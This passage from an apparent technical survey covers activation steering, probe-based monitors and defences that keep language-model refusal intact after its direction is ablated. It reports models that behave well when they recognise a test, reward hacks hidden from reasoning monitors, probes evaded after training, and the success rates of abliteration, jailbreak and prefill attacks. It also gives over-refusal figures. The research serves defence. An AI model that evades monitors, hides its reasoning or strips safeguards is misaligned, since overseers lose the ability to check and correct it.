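Researchers have also used single controls on larger commercial models, for example to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness raised the measured misalignment rate from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents this work as an influential case for simple steering over more elaborate methods.

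The increase suggests that the unsteered score was too favourable. But steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the chosen concept, so the 8% is best compared with the rate after equally strong steering along unrelated directions.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a more detailed account of one control in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

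They traced the drop to the model's attention heads. An attention head scores each earlier token by matching a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. Features for detecting harm affected the keys, and a refusal feature affected the query. Together, these features lowered the score of the correct option, so the heads stopped attending to it. Turning down that one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, recovering about 45 of the 52 lost percentage points.

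Anthropic describes these results as preliminary. They show how precisely researchers can control a behaviour when they have traced its mechanism, but this behaviour was unusually simple, a choice between two letters. The same adjustment that restores accuracy on an exam would also weaken the model's attempt to withhold an answer from someone who had announced a harmful purpose.

### When one control moves several things

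Steering along a direction that represents one concept can still affect other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using generated sentences that varied in four known ways: active or passive voice, present or past tense, sentiment, and subject area. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

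The autoencoders separated the concepts well by the usual measures. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes for a concept kept improving noticeably as they were given more features, up to at least ten.

The researchers then picked the best steering feature for each value of a concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They measured the result with probes at the last layer, as a stand-in for the model's output, and calculated

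selectivity = size of the change in the target / total size of the changes in other concepts' values

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total is spread over seven to nine other values, each of which moved about half as much as the target on average, so the steering was far from precise. The best single features did much better, with selectivity above 1 in several cases.

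The side effects were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of 0.93 to 1.00). In principle, a developer who had measured a control's side effects could therefore cancel some of them with a second control, but would then have to maintain both. The experiments also used small models writing template sentences, so the result may not hold for a chat model deciding whether to refuse.

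Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reported a more basic difficulty in choosing the right feature and steering strength. They repeated some of Anthropic's steering demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders for all 32 layers. Some worked well. For example, turning up a coffee feature made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other results depended heavily on the steering strength.

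| Label of the feature | Prompt | Strength | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 5 | Coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | 8 | Hot tea, and the grammar begins to fail |
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 1 | Soccer |
| Tennis | My favorite sport is | 2 | Tennis, then other sports |

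Labels were also unreliable. More than 150 features across the layers had labels that mentioned coffee. Three had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently, and one of them responded to the letters "coff". Turning that feature down made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". A developer who picked a safety control by its label could also change the wrong behavior, with worse consequences.

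Ronge and colleagues chose examples to look for weaknesses, so their results don't show how often steering fails. Their criticism also applies more to labelled autoencoder features than to persona vectors, whose designers picked the layer by testing its effect on behaviour. But the effect of any steering vector depends on its strength and the context. A developer needs to test a control across the full range of strengths and prompts it will be used with, and to measure behaviour that the control should not change.

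### Accurate readings in the wrong place

Steering shows a developer when a feature has no effect on the behaviour, but monitoring does not. A probe on a downstream copy that doesn't help cause the behaviour can be accurate for a long time, because the copy follows its source. The probe fails when an unusual prompt triggers the behaviour through another route that doesn't activate the copy. The developer could not have found this problem in the original test data, because the usual source was active every time the behaviour occurred.

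Moving the probe to the source wouldn't help it detect the other route either. Monitoring therefore depends less on whether the probe reads a cause than on whether every cause affects the activations the probe reads, while steering has to act on a cause.

The best place to read a feature may not be the best place to control it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found different autoencoder features for detecting a concept in the input and for producing it in the output, which is why they selected features by their estimated effect on the output. In such a model, the developer needs at least two locations, one for the probe and one for the control, and has to check both after retraining.

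Adding more probes is a natural response, but several probes on copies of the same source share the source's mistakes. If the source fails to register a coded request for poison, every copy also misses it. More formally, if each probe's error has a shared part and an individual part, the average of n probes has

error variance = shared variance + individual variance / n

If the probes' errors have a shared variance of 0.6 and an individual variance of 0.4, averaging ten probes reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.64. If all of the error were individual, averaging would reduce it to 0.1. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, which is another case of common-cause failure.

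The model's own defences can share the error too. When Karne softened the wording of harmful requests, the harmfulness reading dropped for the same requests that the model became willing to answer. A monitor that reads the signal behind refusals will tend to be least reliable on the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, which is where a developer needs it most.

### Monitors in use

Companies use activation probes on real traffic, mostly to detect misuse. The probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes cyberattack-detection probes that informed monitors Google now runs on Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

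Averaging is one reason a probe can fail on long inputs. If a probe scores 5 on 20 tokens and 0 elsewhere, its average is 1 over a 100-token prompt but only 0.001 over 100,000 tokens. Using the highest scores instead avoids this dilution, but a longer document then has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. The researchers designed probes that handled long inputs better, but found that these probes also needed varied training data. Combining a probe with a language model that examines the text gave the best balance of accuracy and computation.

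Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined probes on the model's activations with separate classifiers that read the conversation, and ran the more demanding checks only on suspicious exchanges. The system used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused only 0.05% of production traffic. In both companies' designs, the probe is a fast first filter, and a different kind of monitor can override its result.

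Some monitors use the model's written output instead of a probe. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude write a short safety assessment of the conversation after each of its responses. With Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

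If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, the monitor, with its 1% false positive rate, would flag 780 of them along with about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. The assessments include a priority score, which helps reviewers decide where to start. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It could still repeat the model's own mistakes, because the model that misjudged a request also assesses the conversation.

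A newer kind of monitor translates activations into ordinary language, so the developer doesn't have to choose a feature in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies received a higher reward when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

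The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activation, not for identifying what caused the model's behaviour, so a description could mention information that the model never used. The researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods, which is a sensible precaution for any reading taken from one location.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic wants tools for monitoring model internals soon. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They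 can supplement monitoring of what a model writes and does, but they can't replace it yet. Some users will also try to evade any monitor, so a working probe needs regular retesting.

### Training on the monitored signal

During training, penalising a reading that tracks bad behaviour can reduce the behaviour, but it can also cause the reading to stop tracking it.

Google accidentally produced an example with written reasoning. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

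If the 26% is an increase in the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that basis, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

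The Google result concerns text. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning without changing anything else, whereas an internal feature that drives behaviour may be harder to hide. But a similar failure is possible inside the network, especially if it can encode the feature in more than one place. Suppose a behaviour needs a total signal of 1, and location A supplies all of it. A developer mistakenly rewards the behaviour, for example through a flawed code test, and penalises the reading at A. Training can keep the reward and avoid the penalty by lowering A to 0 and raising another location, B, to 1. The feature is still single-sourced, but its source is now B, which the developer isn't monitoring, so the behaviour continues while the monitor at A reads 0.

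How likely this is depends on how the penalty affects the weights. If training sends gradients back through the probe, it directly rewards changes to the activations at A. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty is only a number assigned to a finished answer, so training favours answers that happen to score well on the probe but doesn't directly reward changes to the activations.

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, using coding tasks on which models learned to cheat. They penalised answers that triggered a deception probe. Some models became honest, especially when the penalty was strong and a second term kept the model close to its original behaviour. Others kept cheating but wrote answers that the probe scored as less deceptive. With or without the penalty, the activations also drifted during training until the probe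 missed some of the deception.

That drift matters even for a developer who never trains on a monitor. The persona vectors and the shared misalignment direction kept working after fairly short fine-tuning, but the coding results show that longer reinforcement learning can make an old probe unreliable. Anchoring a concept is meant to fix its direction in advance, but nobody has shown that an anchor would hold through this kind of training. A low reading after retraining could therefore mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the probe no longer tracks it. To find out which, the developer has to retest the probe on new examples of the behaviour that were labelled without using the probe.

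Preventive steering raises a milder version of the same problem. It doesn't penalise the reading, so it doesn't directly push the trait into other directions. But it removes the pressure to learn the trait along one direction, and the training data might still teach it along another. A low reading on the steering vector would then be poor evidence that the steering had worked. *Persona Vectors* measured success by scoring the models' answers, which would detect the trait whichever direction produced it.

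## Training refusal to survive the loss of a direction

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop anyone from ablating a direction in it, but can train the model to keep refusing afterwards. Several groups have tried this since 2024. Their methods usually lower the success rate of attacks, but it is harder to tell whether they create redundant copies of the refusal feature.

### Why refusals share a direction

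Ordinary safety training may concentrate refusal in one direction partly because most refusals begin with the same few words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in OLMo-2 1B, an open chat model with about a billion parameters.

A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a vector that belongs to that token. Training on a refusal that begins with token r pushes the final activation along

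w_r − (the average token vector, weighted by the model's current predictions)

where w_r is the vector for r. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", then w_r is the same for a request about fraud as for one about explosives. Unless the second term cancels it, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests the same way.

Labunets measured this concentration with a quantity called stable rank. Take the difference between each harmful request's activation and the average harmless activation, and add up the squared lengths of these differences. Then find the single direction that accounts for as much of the total as possible:

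stable rank = total squared length / squared length along the strongest direction

If the total is 10 and the strongest direction accounts for 9, the stable rank is about 1.1, and ablating that direction removes 90% of the total. If two directions account for 5 each, the stable rank is 2, and ablating one removes only half.

The stable rank of the opening tokens themselves is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening. Twelve refusals have a stable rank of 1 if they all begin with "I", and 3 if they use three openings four times each. In OLMo-2, the differences for sets of 60 harmful prompts had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

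To test whether varied openings help, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens in equal numbers. Labunets compared the versions at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference-of-means direction stopped fewer of their refusals. Throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

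The test used one small model, and the attack removed only one direction. A higher stable rank also doesn't imply spare copies of the refusal signal, because a model that splits the signal evenly between two directions may need both. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Longer refusals and more attention heads

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) had already changed the wording of refusals much more in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. (Abliteration permanently removes the refusal direction by editing the model's weights.) They trained three models on refusals that open with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why. Few of these refusals start alike because the opening depends on the topic.

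They then removed a refusal direction from each model's weights, choosing the one that stopped the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusals after the edit, original model | Refusals after the edit, longer refusals | Coherent answers after the edit, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
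| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

Before the edit, all the models refused at least 93% of the harmful requests. The judge labeled answers only as safe or unsafe, so it may have counted some incoherent answers as refusals, but there were too few to explain the difference.

The edit also harmed the general abilities of the retrained models more than those of the originals. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 46.4% to 41.8% in the retrained version and from 47.5% to 46.8% in the original. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's general abilities. Entanglement may deter an attacker who wants a useful model, but a spare copy would protect differently, by letting refusal survive the edit without other losses.

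A simpler possibility is that the edit missed a decision the model makes while writing its answer. The researchers computed the direction from activations before the answer begins, but in a longer refusal, the model declines only after the overview.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) aims to spread refusal over components instead of words. It reports that safety in current models relies on a small group of attention heads, and proposes switching off heads at random during safety training so that more heads learn to support refusal. It reports that this improves robustness without reducing general ability. But heads that all write to one refusal direction would still fail together if someone ablated that direction. Random dropout also prepares a model poorly for an attacker who targets the most important heads.

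### Removing the direction during training

A more direct approach is to ablate the refusal direction while training the model to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) presented a version called ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They found that several kinds of jailbreak prompt lower the model's activation along the refusal direction, and that restoring the activation made those prompts fail. Ablation could therefore simulate many attacks during training without the computation needed to generate the prompts.

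ReFAT minimises

L = −p log P(refusal, with the direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal, intact model) − log P(helpful answer)

where p is the probability of ablating the direction. The first two terms are averages over harmful requests and the third is an average over harmless ones. Because training changes the activations, the researchers recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

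After this training, ablating the refusal direction made Llama-3-8B give harmful answers to 10.4% of harmful requests, compared with 53.3% for the original model. The rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B. Some prompts still worked by drawing the model into another language or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied requests.

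*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which ablates one fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. The training also includes answers that have begun to comply, so that the model learns to stop partway and refuse. The table shows how the ablation probability affected Llama-3-8B.

| Ablation probability in training | Harmful answers after ablation | Harmless requests refused |
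|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The harmless requests were ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. Protection appeared abruptly between 0.3 and 0.5, and over-refusal rose steeply after that. A model can refuse without its usual signal by refusing more readily in general, and the last two rows suggest that this happened.

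The two studies reach different conclusions about whether to recompute the direction. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it, ablation still produced harmful answers 75.8% of the time, far more than Yu and colleagues found in the same model. The training procedures differed in other ways, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Both methods remove only one direction at a time. The model could satisfy the training objective by moving refusal to a second direction, which an attacker could then find and remove in the same way.

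### Fail-closed alignment

Engineers call a safety system fail-closed if a partial failure leaves it in the safe state, like a gas valve that shuts when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, since losing one direction is enough to make the model comply. Their training procedure tries to give the model several independent causes of refusal:

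1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is ablated at every layer and token. Meanwhile, keep its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

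Ablating several directions takes some care when they aren't perpendicular. Suppose the first two are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an activation is (3, 4, 5). Ablating the first leaves (0, 4, 5). Ablating the second then leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which again has a component along the first. Coalson and Hong therefore remove the whole span, meaning every combination of the listed directions:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

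The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that form a basis for the span. Here they could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the result is (0, 0, 5).

The training loss has two parts. For a harmful request x and a refusal y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the first part is

L_safe = −Σ log P(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y, with the span removed)

This is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability despite the ablation. For a harmless request, the second part is

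L_util = Σ KL(P_original ‖ P_current)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. If the original gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, and the current model gives each 50%, that token adds about 0.37 to the loss. If the probabilities match, it adds nothing. The ablation does not apply to this part.

The training minimises L_safe + λL_util. Raising λ from 0 to 2 made Gemma-2-2B answer 94.5% of harmless requests instead of 40.8%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong used λ = 1 for the main experiments. They took the training refusals from the original model because refusals written by another model would also have taught a new style.

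### Results on five models

Coalson and Hong trained five chat models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, to fail closed and attacked them with six kinds of jailbreak. The attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with about 28% on the original models and 2.1% to 11.1% on models trained with four other defences. The fail-closed models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences.

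That 88.5% is an average over two tests. The fail-closed models answered about 97% of ordinary instructions, almost as many as the originals, but about 80% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 92% for the originals. Llama-2-7B's rate on these lookalike requests fell from 72% to 46%. So the method still increased over-refusal, though less than competing methods did.

Latent adversarial training came closest to matching fail-closed alignment. It searches for small changes to a model's activations that produce harmful answers, then trains the model to resist them. Attacks against it succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, and the difference of 0.44 percentage points from fail-closed alignment was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Fail-closed alignment has a clearer advantage in refusing fewer harmless requests.

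Some attacks also still succeed often, despite the low averages. One kind of jailbreak worked 21.5% of the time against Gemma-2-9B, although latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal both reduced it to zero. When an attacker could write the first few words of the answer, the fail-closed version of Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time, even though attacks on it succeeded only 0.5% of the time in the main tests, the lowest rate of the five models. Evidently one attack can still disable all of its causes of refusal at once. Attackers who tried up to 7,200 random variations of a prompt succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 12% of those to Gemma-2-2B, down from 98% and 82%.

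### Are the ten directions spare copies?

Coalson and Hong looked for spare copies in Llama-3-8B by adding the directions one at a time and by ablating them together.

Three of the ten directions, when added individually, made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, and two more made it refuse more than 20%. Ablating all ten together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each round of training removed only the newest direction. Ablating that model's ten directions together raised the rate to 97%. This model had also learned several directions that could cause refusal, but refusal still depended on them as a group.

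The comparison is good evidence that the model must be trained with all the earlier directions removed to become independent of them. It is weaker evidence that the ten directions back each other up. If the model refuses almost everything with all ten removed, something outside the list is enough to cause refusal, and that unknown mechanism could be causing most refusals even when the ten are present. The tenth round also trains the model to refuse under this same ablation, so the 1% result mainly shows that the training carried over to new requests.

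The last five directions hardly responded to harmful requests, so "ten copies" is a poor description of what the model learned. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't find.

The first five directions responded to harmful requests. One kind of jailbreak weakened all five by 10% to 15%, and two others weakened the first two by more than half and the next three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong emphasise that some directions always remained active, as a backup must. But each of these attacks weakened all five, so the directions don't fail independently.

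A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction. Coalson and Hong found one direction by the usual difference between averages and another by optimisation, then ablated each separately. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. Embedding-based training resembles latent adversarial training but disturbs the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens instead of later activations.

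| Training | Average jailbreak success | Harmful answers, average-based direction ablated | Harmful answers, optimised direction ablated | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Embedding-based | 3.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Latent adversarial | 2.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.8% | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed | 0.5% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

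Latent adversarial training made the model resist jailbreaks about as well as DeepRefusal did, yet ablating one direction still disabled about half of its refusals. Resistance to jailbreak prompts therefore does not show that refusal is redundantly encoded. But in another model, Gemma-2-9B, ablating either direction had almost no effect after the same training.

Embedding-based training protected Llama-3-8B against ablation as well as fail-closed training did, but it left the model answering only 18% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A model that refuses nearly everything suspicious can survive ablation without having learned a separate way to recognise harm, so developers need over-refusal rates to interpret ablation results.

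In the fail-closed model, ablating one newly optimised direction restored harmful answers to 17% of requests, although ablating all ten training directions had done so for only 1%. An attacker could search for a new direction instead of using those from training. Averaged over four models and both searches, ablation restored 2.5% of harmful answers after fail-closed training, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% after the other defences. These tests removed one new direction at a time, so they don't show how well the models would withstand an attacker who repeatedly finds and removes directions.

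### Hiding the direction

Some newer defences make the refusal direction harder to estimate. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, object that earlier methods leave harmful and harmless activations easy to tell apart, so an attacker can always compute another direction from new prompts. Their training reduces this separation, which they measure at each layer as

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

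where the averages and variances are those of the activations' readings along the refusal direction. If harmful requests average 7 and harmless ones average 2, with a variance of 0.5 each, d is 25. If training brings the averages to 4.6 and 4.4 without changing the variances, d falls to 0.04, and the difference between the averages says little about refusal. Other terms in the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

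This is possible because an MLP can distinguish harmful from harmless requests even when their averages are the same. After INSEP, the model may therefore still have only one source of refusal, in a form that the usual ablation does not remove.

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP had the best average combined score. The researchers also measured whether answers were coherent and direct, because a harm classifier will usually label gibberish as safe.

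Truong's *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) hides the refusal direction by editing weights without further training. The edit replaces the refusal signal with random vectors, or aliases, and adjusts the later weights to detect them. In Llama-3-8B, this modestly raised a score for how strongly the model refuses after ablation, from 5.7 to 7.8. The score rose much more in Gemma-2-9B, from −16.0 to −1.3, but remained negative, and accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Anyone who has the unedited weights can also bypass the defence, so a developer would have to apply it before the first release.

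### Resistance to changes in the weights

Researchers have tested several of these defences by editing the model's weights. Abu Shairah and colleagues, Truong, and Brugere and colleagues removed directions from the weights. Coalson and Hong also switched off neurons that mattered for safety but not for general ability. In three of their four original models, this produced harmful answers at least 85% of the time and reduced general accuracy by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, reaching the same rate of harmful answers typically reduced general accuracy by about 19%.

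These tests don't cover further training, which is a different threat. Xie and colleagues exclude it from the scope of DeepRefusal, and Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate problem that they did not evaluate. Coalson and Hong tested prompts, directions and neurons, but did not retrain their defended models on harmful answers.

Redundancy could easily help less against training on harmful answers. Someone who ablates a direction has to find it first, while this training adjusts every weight that contributes to a refusal, whether or not anyone has identified it. Training could therefore weaken all the copies together. The unlearning experiments are another reason for caution, because models that passed tests right after training often changed back quickly. A fair test would give the original and defended models the same harmful training and compare how soon each stops refusing.

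### What the developer can no longer see

A model that refuses after its developer has removed every known refusal direction must be using something the developer hasn't identified. Coalson and Hong acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their method works. Such a model is harder to audit because the developer can check that it refuses a set of test requests, but can't inspect the unknown mechanism to see what triggers it or predict which untested requests it will miss.

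The same uncertainty makes over-refusal harder to correct. If an ordinary model refuses harmless medical questions, a developer can weaken the refusal direction slightly and check whether those refusals stop. In the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions stopped almost no refusals of harmful requests. If refusals of harmless requests use the same hidden mechanism, adjusting the known directions won't correct them either. The developer would have to retrain the model on examples of the mistake and then check whether that had weakened refusals elsewhere.

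Such mistakes did occur. Gemma-2-9B answered all 50 of the harmless lookalike requests before fail-closed training and only 76% of them afterwards.

Hiding the direction creates a similar problem for monitoring. A probe that measures harmfulness along the difference-in-means direction would lose much of its signal after INSEP, though a nonlinear probe might still work. Aliases are less of a problem in principle, because the developer chooses the random vectors and can keep a record. But outside auditors who have only the published weights would face the same obstacle as an attacker.
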